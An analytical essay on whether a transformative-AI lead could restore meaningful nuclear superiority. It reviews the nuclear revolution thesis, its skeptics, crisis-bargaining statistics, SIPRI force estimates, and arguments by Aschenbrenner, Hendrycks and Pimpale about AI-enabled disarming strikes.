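# Whether transformative AI could make superiority over a nuclear-armed rival meaningful again

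## The nuclear revolution thesis and what superiority means

The nuclear revolution thesis holds that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state gains very little from being stronger than its rival once each can devastate the other after absorbing any attack. American scholars developed the thesis between 1946 and the end of the Cold War, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind, and academic work on nuclear weapons still tends to start from it.

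The thesis depends on a technical condition, that neither side can destroy or block the other's means of retaliation. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the pace of research at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might change that. Or it might leave both sides able to retaliate but make one so much richer and better equipped that its lead is useful anyway. Superiority here means a lead over a rival in forces, technology or wealth. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Moscow as secretary of state, called strategic nuclear superiority meaningless in 1974, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2024). By 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that a coming Soviet superiority was cause for concern.

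### Why victory stops being possible

The argument dates from the year after Hiroshima, when Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, responded to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie argued that this is true only if the attacker has no reason to fear retaliation. An attacker that does fear it gains little by destroying the other side's cities hours or days before losing its own. Brodie also considered a government that evacuates its cities as it strikes. Its people might survive if there were enough time between the two blows, but its industrial plant would be destroyed. The victor would be left with far more physical destruction than any defeated nation had ever suffered, including Germany in 1945.

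Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Brodie thought a good chance of it was enough, or even just the belief that the chance was good. He gave no formula, but his reasoning can be written as one. Suppose an attack is sure to win a prize worth V to the attacker, retaliation would destroy cities worth D to it, and the chance of retaliation is p. Attacking is worthwhile only if V > p × D, or p < V/D. If the cities are worth a hundred times as much as the prize, a one per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain.

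Brodie therefore believed it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent and better defences against them. He thought the main purpose of armed forces was now to avert wars rather than win them.

His essay was more conditional than its reputation suggests. He wrote that a bomb a state could use without fear of substantial retaliation would clearly encourage aggression, and that a secret monopoly would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also expected some powers to pull far ahead in the vehicles that carry the bomb, and thought such a lead could matter a good deal until the others caught up. So his first recommendation was to guarantee the ability to retaliate. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter also argued that two states do not automatically deter each other just because both can deliver nuclear weapons,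 and that the requirements for deterrence are stringent.

Robert Jervis gives the fullest version of the thesis. He attacked American war planning in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and set out the general theory in *The meaning of the nuclear revolution* (1989). The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in her contribution to Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, divides that theory into a material fact and its consequences. The fact is mutual second-strike capability, which means that neither side can strike first and eliminate the other's ability to retaliate. Before 1945 a state generally had to beat an enemy's forces before it could ruin the enemy's society, but now even the losing side can ruin the winner's. Victory in the old sense is therefore no longer possible, and a state protects itself by threatening punishment because it can no longer block an attack.

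*Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023), a synthesis of the theory and its recent critics, adds that, according to the theory, once both sides are vulnerable, it is nearly impossible for either to regain an advantage. AI bears most directly on this part of the thesis. Jervis allowed for one exception in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, where he wrote that only acquiring a first-strike capability could dispel the fear of devastation. Without that capability, military advantage no longer assures a decisive victory.

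Kenneth Waltz took the argument furthest. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, he argued that nuclear weapons are a tremendous force for peace. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his later work, quotes him as holding that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one", and that the same is true of conventional forces. On this view, a large army is no better than a small one if using it risks a nuclear reply. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he also argued that no state can build a conventional defence against the United States, and that only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from imposing its will. Charles Glaser's *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) belongs to the same late Cold War body of work, in which scholars developed an insight about deterrence into a theory of how nuclear powers should arm and behave.

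### Bargaining when nobody can win

Rivals still have disputes under these conditions, and one of them still has to give way. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state with superior forces could make up for caring less about the issue. When neither side can win a war, by Avey's account of the theory, only resolve is left to decide the dispute. The side defending what it already has is usually more resolved. Jervis thought that defenders had this advantage long before 1945, and that mutual vulnerability magnified it. Avey cites a later study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that is consistent with this view. They found that nuclear weapons, and nuclear superiority too, help a state deter others but do not help it compel them to change course.

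Berlin in 1961 is the standard illustration. West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and NATO's armies could not have held it. Gavin recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on what nuclear weapons could do there. Schelling reasoned that an early threat of all-out nuclear war was not believable, and that using a few weapons on the battlefield would either lead to a pause or escalate to general war. If the United States did use them, its aim should be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", and destroying the target would be incidental. Strategists call this competition in risk-taking. Each side takes steps that make an uncontrolled war a little more likely, and the side that can bear less risk backs down. Gavin doubts that Schelling had a good account of how the crisis would end, since the Soviets might have mistaken a signal for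 the start of a full attack.

Avey points out a tension in the theory. If both sides run risks to show resolve, war becomes more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that vulnerability keeps the peace. He prefers to treat risk-taking as one possible result of stalemate, not as part of the theory's core. The core requires only that each side can devastate the other, which makes risks look dangerous and leads states to take fewer of them over time.

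### The vocabulary of first and second strikes

A state has a *secure second strike* when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage in return. Britain, the simplest case, keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the submarine carries about 40 warheads. An enemy that destroyed every other British weapon but could not find the submarine would still face retaliation from it.

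When both sides have such a force, they are in a state of *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two prominent critics of the thesis, say MAD existed between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1965 to 1990. In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of Lieber and Press's book, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that American officials had adopted a strategy of fighting and winning a nuclear war well before 1990. The disagreement is partly about words, because MAD can mean a physical situation, as it does here, or a policy of accepting that situation.

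*Counterforce* means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. A *splendid first strike* is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, and a state that could carry one out would have *nuclear primacy*. To achieve this against China, by Kristensen and Korda's figures, the United States would have to destroy or disable roughly 340 silos, about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and six submarines before any of them fired. Many of the silos may be empty, but the attacker would have to know which ones.

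*Damage limitation* is the more modest use of the same tools, together with missile defences, to reduce the harm from retaliation without eliminating it. If an attacker destroyed every intercontinental missile on Russian soil, Russia would lose about 892 of the 1,596 warheads on its long-range missiles, by SIPRI's figures. About 704 would remain on submarines, though fewer in practice because some boats would be in port. The value of such a reduction depends on how many warheads a society can bear. According to Craig and Amadae, Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would put an end to the United Kingdom.

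*Launch on warning* means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. The US Defense Department believes that China is adopting a posture of this kind, called "early warning counterstrike". According to the department, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars then probably confirm the alert, in time for a launch order before the first warhead arrives.

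### How the weapons survive

*Missile submarines* survive by staying hidden. All of Britain's operational warheads are on submarines, and so are 240 of the 290 in France's stockpile. The United States also relies heavily on them. About 970 of its 1,670 deployed strategic warheads are on submarines at sea or in port, with 400 on land-based missiles and 300 at bomber bases.

*Mobile launchers* rely on movement and concealment. Russia and China both field them in numbers, and the United States has none. Russia puts more of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers, than on submarines. China favours land even more, with about 409 warheads for land-based intercontinental missiles and 72 for submarines. It is uncertain how much the submarines add to China's ability to strike the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons,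 2025* (2025) judged that they could not hit the continental United States from the waters where they operate, though Kristensen and Korda now think that all six submarines carry the JL-3, which has a range above 10,000 kilometres.

*Silos* cannot be hidden or moved, and commercial satellites photograph new ones under construction. Concrete and steel protect the missile inside, so an attacker has to put a warhead very close to each silo. The defender also benefits from spreading its warheads across many silos. The United States keeps 400 missiles in silos with one warhead on each, so an attacker would have to use at least 400 warheads to destroy 400. The defender's other option is to launch the missiles on warning of an attack.

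*Bombers* are easy to destroy on the ground, so they survive only if they take off or disperse in time. They are the smallest part of each of the three large arsenals. Russia lost some of its bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda are unsure how many of the rest still work. China gives about 20 bombers a nuclear role.

States that can afford it keep several kinds of nuclear forces. The usual reason given is insurance, since a breakthrough against submarines would not help an attacker against silos. The Cato Institute (2013) doubts that this explains the US mix. It argues that the mix grew out of competition between the military services and that the justifications came later. The more sophisticated justification was that the United States might need to strike first, to destroy Soviet nuclear forces on behalf of European allies.

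The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| of which deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 | none |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

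These numbers are less certain than they look. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and official data on deployments ended with it. A month later, the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. The Chinese total is even less certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

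China's low number of deployed warheads matters as much as its total. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, so its ability to retaliate depends on depots and transport surviving too, or on enough notice to arm the missiles before an attack. A count of launchers therefore overstates how ready the force is on an ordinary day.

### What should follow if leaders believe it

A government that accepted the thesis would stop building warheads once it could retaliate reliably, because more of them would not change the outcome of a war. It would not spend money on missile defence, and arms races would wind down. Allies and strategic territory would lose much of their value, since a state that nobody can safely attack has less need for buffers or allied armies. Some proponents, including Waltz, also argued that the managed spread of nuclear weapons to more states would not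 be especially dangerous.

The thesis's central prediction, as Avey states it, is that both nuclear war and major conventional war should be unlikely between states with survivable arsenals, because a conventional war could escalate. Nuclear weapons would therefore deter more than nuclear strikes, though nuclear powers may well attack countries without the bomb. Jervis also expected crises between the superpowers to be rare, and political outcomes to have little to do with either the nuclear or the conventional balance.

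Much of this depends on what leaders believe. Jervis knew that many officials still thought of nuclear forces as if they were conventional ones, and he considered this a mistake. Critics reply that states competed too hard and for too long for a mistake to explain their behavior. But Rovner, in *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, finds that leaders on the brink of war did show the restraint that the thesis predicts.

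### Four things a lead might buy

People who disagree about whether superiority matters often have different benefits in mind. The most dramatic is disarming a rival, either through a splendid first strike or because the rival knows one would succeed. The two camps agree about this benefit more than it seems. Brodie and Jervis both allowed that a state free from the fear of retaliation would be in a different position, so AI that delivered such freedom would remove the condition their logic depends on without refuting the logic itself.

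Whether a state can limit the damage a rival does to it is harder to settle, because damage limitation comes in degrees. Proponents of the thesis say that past a certain level of destruction, neither side can hope to come out appreciably better than the other. According to Rovner, American leaders kept investing in accurate warheads and better surveillance to reduce the damage they expected from a war, and they believed this made their threats more credible. A president might see a real difference between losing five cities and losing fifty, and still not want to lose five.

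Superiority could give a state leverage in a crisis without a shot being fired, because if both governments expect the stronger side to suffer less in a war, that side may hold out longer. Proponents of the thesis reply that resolve decides such contests, and Craig and Amadae point out that the United States made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba despite massive nuclear superiority. Jervis's own work complicates that reply. He noticed that planners who saw no military use in superiority wanted it anyway because they thought the Russians believed in it, and that such beliefs can sustain themselves. Superiority could therefore affect a negotiation even if it had no effect on the battlefield.

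The last benefit is outcompeting a rival without war, by growing faster, building better non-nuclear forces and drawing other countries away from it. Craig and Amadae doubt that even a very large lead would achieve much. After the Cold War the United States held a lead in power unprecedented in modern history, yet it could not safely invade Russia or China, or even seriously coerce them, because both kept their second-strike arsenals. But nuclear arsenals are good at preventing invasion and coercion in particular. A lagging state cannot plausibly threaten nuclear war over lost export markets or a defecting ally, for much the same reason that Schelling did not believe in an early threat of all-out war over Berlin.

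## The view that superiority never stopped mattering

If the thesis is right, the Cold War should have become calmer once both superpowers could retaliate. Lieber and Press put that moment in 1965, yet the competition went on for another 25 years. American leaders also spent decades trying to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Rovner points out that, under the thesis, they had little reason to worry, because new nuclear powers should become cautious.

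Four recent books by Lieber and Press, Brendan Green, Mark Bell and Francis Gavin start from this puzzle. Avey calls these writers "revolution skeptics". They accept that nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear powers are unlikely. But they think that a state can still gain or lose a great deal by being ahead or behind, and that leaders who competed understood their situation better than the theorists did.

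### Why a stalemate might not last

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press (2020) argue that stalemate is hard to reach, that a state can lose it, and that it does not end competition even while it lasts.

To find out how large an arsenal must be to deter an attack, Lieber and Press looked at how the United States planned for war as Soviet forces grew. They use four standards, which Craig and Amadae summarise. Under *existential deterrence*, a few weapons are enough even if they might not survive an attack. *Minimum deterrence* requires a small force with some prospect of surviving. *Assured retaliation* requires weapons that will definitely survive, and *assured destruction* requires enough of them to ruin the attacker. By Lieber and Press's dating, the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, had an existential deterrent from 1950, a minimum deterrent from 1956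 and assured retaliation only from 1962.

Early in that period, the United States planned an overwhelming pre-emptive strike in case the Soviet Union threatened to attack. Lieber and Press maintain that American analysts had accurate intelligence about Soviet forces, so the planners understood the danger from Soviet bombs and still thought that striking first might work. If so, a state can have nuclear weapons for more than a decade without its rival treating retaliation as certain.

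While one side is still working towards assured retaliation, its rival has a reason to stop it. Competition continues even after both sides have assured destruction, because each still wants to limit the damage it would suffer. Lieber and Press also worry that a state losing a conventional war may use a few nuclear weapons to stop it, which gives its opponent a reason to prepare to destroy those weapons.

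The claim that stalemate is reversible matters most for AI. Lieber and Press expect new technology to weaken deterrence in several of the world's most dangerous disputes, and support this with calculations of how well modern weapons could destroy their targets. Craig and Amadae reject the book's political conclusions but do not contest its technical ones, granting for the sake of argument that the United States may be close to being able to win a nuclear war.

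Some of the book's historical evidence is weaker. Lieber and Press note that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, and China fought the United States in Korea, even though their opponents had nuclear weapons. Craig and Amadae reply that the thesis is about major wars between nuclear powers, and none of these conflicts was one. The examples show that nuclear weapons fail to deter some attacks, which Jervis had not denied.

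### Arms control as a form of competition

Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders sought advantage through arms control treaties as well as through weapons. If so, the treaties do not show that these leaders had accepted stalemate and saw no use in a lead. Green's evidence includes declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. According to Avey, Green attributes the competition to a combination of technology, military operations and domestic politics.

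The 1972 interim agreement between Washington and Moscow shows how a treaty can serve competition. It froze the number of missile launchers, where the Soviet Union was ahead and still building, but did not limit accuracy or the number of warheads per missile, where the United States led. Someone who thought superiority was meaningless would not have cared which of these the treaty left open.

In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Austin Long reported that Soviet leaders doubted their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. They had some reason to, because the US Navy had succeeded in tracking Soviet missile submarines. The leaders who would have had to order retaliation were less sure of it than outside analysts, who could count thousands of Soviet warheads and conclude that it was certain. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so an American lead might have affected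 Soviet decisions even if enough warheads would have survived.

A leader can worry about a disarming strike without giving way in a dispute, and military staffs have a duty to plan for the worst. The Soviet Union could also respond by building more weapons or preparing to launch them sooner, and either response would have reduced what the United States gained.

Bell sees alliances as another reason for the American commitment to superiority and damage limitation. His argument appears in Shimko, Avey and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 16-33* (2025), a set of reviews of a book by James Lebovic. The United States had promised to defend distant countries and wanted to keep them from building their own nuclear weapons. A promise to fight for West Germany is easier to believe if the country making it expects to lose fewer cities. This may also help explain why Britain and France, with fewer such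 promises to keep, settled for much smaller arsenals. Avey similarly concludes from the skeptics' books that the pressures they describe do not push all nuclear states equally towards competition.

### The statistical dispute

A state can want superiority for decades without benefiting from it, so political scientists began to count the outcomes of disputes to find out whether superiority helped. The January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* included two such studies, which had conflicting results.

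In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) starts from the competition in risk-taking that Schelling described. Kroenig argues that superiority makes a state more willing to run risks because the state expects to suffer less if war comes.

Brodie's reasoning implies that a state should accept a risk of war no greater than the value of the prize divided by the damage war would do to it. Suppose two states value the prize equally, but war would do damage worth 20 times the prize to the first and 50 times the prize to the second. The first can then accept a 5 per cent chance of war and the second only 2 per cent. If the risk rises to 3 per cent, the second should back down.

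The argument fails if both states would suffer about equally however many more weapons one of them has, as proponents of the nuclear revolution believe. Both would then tolerate the same risk.

Kroenig tested his theory on 52 crisis dyads, or pairs of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis. In a blog post about the article, Kroenig (2013) defines superiority as having a larger arsenal than the opponent and victory as achieving one's goals in the crisis. He found that the superior state was more likely to win, even after he adjusted for conventional military strength and for how states get into nuclear crises. He also found some support for the rival idea that the side with more at stake tends to win. The sample is small, and its dyads are not all independent because one crisis can contribute several.

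Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellent threats, which demand that another state change its behaviour or face force. They argue that such threats work best when the challenger can seize what it wants or can carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory rather than capture it, and using them over anything short of survival would have serious consequences for the attacker.

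Sechser and Fuhrmann's data cover 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, some of them before nuclear weapons existed. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book on the subject, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and states without nuclear weapons 32 per cent. Nuclear states facing non-nuclear targets succeeded 16 per cent of the time. The main measure counts a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands, though Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested for partial success.

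Those percentages rest on few cases. Nuclear states succeeded ten times, which implies about 50 attempts, and six more successes would have raised their success rate to that of other states. The figures are reasonable evidence that nuclear weapons don't make a state's demands much more likely to succeed, but poor evidence that they make them less likely to.

The two studies can both be right, because they compare different states and define success differently. Every state in Kroenig's sample has nuclear weapons, and he asks whether the one with more does better. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and most of the threats in their data came from states without them. If a state with the larger arsenal refuses a rival's demand and the rival gives up, the state has won by Kroenig's standard, because it achieved its goal. Sechser and Fuhrmann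 count the same event as a failed threat by the rival. Superiority could therefore help a state deter without helping it compel, which is what Sechser and Fuhrmann's later study found.

The Cuban missile crisis fits neither description well. The Soviet Union started it by putting missiles in Cuba, but the United States then demanded their removal, so either could be considered the challenger. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley uses the case to ask whether some of their findings depend on arbitrary choices of this kind. He also notes that ambitious states, and states in dangerous places, are more likely to build nuclear weapons. If those states also pick harder fights, their success rate will understate how much the weapons help them.

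A more basic difficulty is that stronger states may ask for more. A contributor to the blog Duck of Minerva imagines 500 crises in which a strong state demands 90 per cent of what is in dispute, and 500 in which a weak state demands 30 per cent. Targets accept half the demands in each group, so a researcher who counted only successes would conclude that strength made no difference. But if a refused demand gains nothing, the strong state gets 45 per cent on average and the weak state 15.

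Glaser, who helped build the case for the nuclear revolution, has since co-written *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), which argues that both camps neglect how states choose their crises. If a state can see a confrontation coming and expects to lose, it can give way early or avoid the dispute. The states that still confront each other are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner from the balance of forces. A surprise threat gives the target no chance to avoid the dispute. In that case, their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), argues that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help the state making the demand. The draft puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

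Other researchers have not settled the matter. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, examined whether the nuclear balance affects who starts a crisis and concluded that the results count against the view that superiority matters. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical findings as conflicting. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflict to differences in how nuclear crises work, which make the result depend on which crises a researcher includes and how the researcher codes them. There are so few cases that these choices can determine the result.

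### How defenders of the thesis reply

Jervis blamed the competition on mistaken thinking and domestic politics. James Lebovic updates this explanation in *The False Promise of Superiority* (2023). He argues that officials pay too much attention to what a rival's weapons could do and too little to what the rival would choose to do. Few disputes would lead any government to use nuclear weapons, so having more of them adds little to a threat.

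Lebovic finds an inconsistency in the American debate over Iran. Some people who said that nuclear superiority gives the United States leverage also warned that a small Iranian arsenal would take that leverage away. If superiority works as they claim, an American advantage of thousands of warheads should preserve that leverage.

Lebovic also calculates how hard it would be to disarm even a small nuclear power. In the roundtable on his book, Maria Rost Rublee quotes his estimate that, even after a highly effective attack on an arsenal of about 15 warheads, there is roughly an even chance that at least one survives and a one-in-three chance that at least three do. If each warhead's fate were independent, an even chance of at least one surviving would mean that the attacker had about a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given warhead, and the chance of three or more surviving would be only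 about 3 per cent. Lebovic's two figures are consistent only if warheads tend to survive in groups, for instance because several sit on a missile the attacker failed to find. That assumption is realistic, and it means that when an attack fails, more warheads could survive than a simple average suggests.

Both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Fuhrmann, who also contributed to the roundtable, thinks Lebovic could have used the case better, but agrees that it is weak evidence for superiority. American conventional forces dominated the Caribbean, so nuclear weapons may not have decided the outcome. American officials did not seem reassured by their nuclear lead, and that lead had not stopped Moscow from sending the missiles. In 1970 the Soviet Union cancelled plans for a submarine base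 at Cienfuegos in Cuba, and Washington got its way more easily than in 1962 even though it had lost most of its nuclear advantage. Fuhrmann has a stake in the argument because his own findings count against superiority. But he also lists crises that seem to support the other side, including two over Taiwan in the 1950s and the Soviet border conflict with China in 1969. In each, the state with nuclear superiority made a demand, at least hinted at its nuclear forces and prevailed, though he thinks other factors cast doubt on how much superiority contributed.

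Craig and Amadae argue that a policy does not necessarily make sense just because a government kept it for decades. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and defended the policy on strategic grounds, but most historians now regard it as a mistake driven mainly by domestic politics. Nuclear weapons programmes also provide jobs, money and influence, so they have defenders whatever their military value. Craig and Amadae argue only that the persistence of the arms race does not rule out these interests as a cause. They also distinguish military planners, who prepared to win a nuclear war, from political leaders, who made concessions to avoid one.

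This is a strong reply to Lieber and Press's argument from the length of the competition. It is weaker against Green, who used records from three administrations, not just war plans. Craig and Amadae also note that Jimmy Carter signed a directive in 1980 committing the United States to a more offensive strategy. They attribute this to politics rather than new Soviet weapons, but a president still made the choice, so planners were not the only ones who wanted more than retaliation.

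Bell thinks that if leaders are so prone to competing by mistake, each government should expect its rivals to compete and prepare accordingly. China may be expanding its arsenal only to make sure it can retaliate against the United States, but Washington still cannot ignore the expansion. Competition could then be sensible for each side even though both would be better off without it. That would explain why the race continues, but not why either side should expect to gain from winning it.

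### What follows for AI

Lieber and Press's view requires less of AI than any of the others. If superiority has always helped at the margin, AI only needs to make it help more. In the earlier example, the first state could accept a 5 per cent risk of war because the damage from war would be 20 times the value of what was in dispute. If AI halved that damage by helping the state find more of its rival's launchers or intercept more of its missiles, the state could accept a 10 per cent risk. It would then have gained an advantage in a crisis, even though the rival could still retaliate.

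In Jervis's and Lebovic's view, the same improvement has almost no value. Superiority would give leaders little advantage unless AI removed nearly all of the retaliation and they trusted that it had.

Green and Long's work suggests that AI could matter before it can do either of these things. A government that suspects its submarines are no longer hidden may behave differently even if its rival cannot find them. It might become more cautious, but it might also build more weapons or put its existing ones on higher alert.

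The crisis statistics are little help in estimating the size of any of these effects. Kroenig measured superiority by arsenal size, so he would count two states with the same number of warheads as equals even if one could track all of the other's submarines. If Downes and Glaser are right, a well-known AI lead might also barely show up in the record of crises, because weaker states would avoid disputes they expected to lose. The lead would be more likely to decide a crisis if the leading state made a sudden demand, or if its new capability surprised a rival already in a confrontation.

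## The view that a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

Brodie and Jervis both made an exception for a state that does not have to fear retaliation, and several writers on AI think a large enough lead in AI could put a state in that position. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in a 2025 Lawfare article that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all cognitive work. They reasoned that the winner's gains depend on whether AGI disrupts deterrence.

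### From tracking launchers to superintelligence

RAND held three workshops on the subject in May and June 2017. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that the participants disagreed about whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in AI that learns to produce realistic fakes, replied that most machine-learning systems are inherently easy to fool, so a state could hide its launchers by fooling the systems used to find them.

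Geist and Lohn thought that a tracking system could be destabilising even if it did not work, as long as the rival believed it did. They set aside superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) because they thought it would transform the world so completely that it had little bearing on the future of nuclear warfare.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, centres the argument on superintelligence. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence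 could be just as decisive.

He also thinks such a lead would likely be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also mentions technologies nobody has thought of yet, including some way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow things down, but he does not think a decisive advantage requires godlike advances.

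The Gulf War is weak evidence for the nuclear part of this claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition did not have to be perfect. Aschenbrenner's other precedent is Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. A defence that stopped the same share of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads would let about 18 through, more than twice as many as Macmillan thought would put an end to the United Kingdom. Aschenbrenner expects the attacker to destroy most of the warheads before launch, which would leave far fewer to intercept, but neither precedent involved anything like that.

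The speed of the advance matters as well as its size. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that deterrence survived partly because progress was slow. Engineers developed the components of the modern intercontinental missile gradually, so no single step overturned the balance. If the United States had acquired the finished missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces diversified.

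### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that AI might bring. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state subdue its adversaries and project power widely while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. Examples include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A *strategic monopoly* would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. It might come from sensors that reveal submarines, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, systems that deceive a rival about what is happening, a missile defence that stops retaliation, or "unknown unknowns".

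Subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly may be hard to separate in practice. A government whose power grid and hospitals have just failed in a cyberattack might threaten nuclear retaliation with its intact arsenal, so an attacker could use such a cyberweapon freely only if it did not believe the threat. Unlike a strategic monopoly, subnuclear dominance therefore depends on the victim's restraint.

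Hendrycks and his co-authors say only that these technologies are possible. They expect rivals to consider sabotaging an AI project rather than waiting to see whether it produces such a technology.

A strategic monopoly is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and they identify the assumptions behind the idea. The first is that AGI would automate most labour and greatly speed up economic and technological progress. The second is that massive economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority. Aschenbrenner argues for this second assumption mostly by analogy, and *Superintelligence Strategy* does so mostly by listing technologies.

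### Pimpale's six requirements

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, tries to explain in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) how an economic and technological lead would become a first-strike capability. His argument does not depend on superintelligence. A longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set between 2032 and 2038, in a world where AI does most programming and almost all routine office work. Pimpale thinks that only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike. He estimates that developing the capability would take two to five years once one of them had a sufficient lead.

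The attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time:

1. Prevent the victim from launching on warning.
2. Locate the victim's missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Locate its mobile launchers for long enough to hit them.
4. Destroy its silos.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

These requirements partly substitute for one another. The better the attacker's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. In the longer essay, Pimpale says missile defence is what makes the scheme viable.

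He claims that states have been unable to meet these requirements on the necessary scale because of the cost, not because of any law of physics. If he is right, AI would only have to make known systems cheap.

The claim applies best to interceptors. In the 1980s the United States considered putting large numbers of them in orbit, a scheme called Brilliant Pebbles, but Pimpale says it abandoned the idea because of the cost. The claim applies less well to submarines because, as Pimpale acknowledges, satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and laser sensors need clear weather. More satellites would give the attacker more chances to look, but they would not remove those limits.

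Pimpale argues that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, a number he thinks governments are willing to accept in a war. But the taboo against using nuclear weapons first does not depend on how many people would die, so leaders might refuse to strike even if they expected few deaths. They would also have to trust that the strike would work.

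### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's argument about cost relies on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A state that fears a first strike can then buy 100 more missiles for $100 million, and its rival has to spend $1 billion to stop them. The state can therefore keep its deterrent even if its rival is several times richer.

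If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival can counter the same 100 missiles for $10 million. Building more missiles then no longer protects the lagging state, because it spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends.

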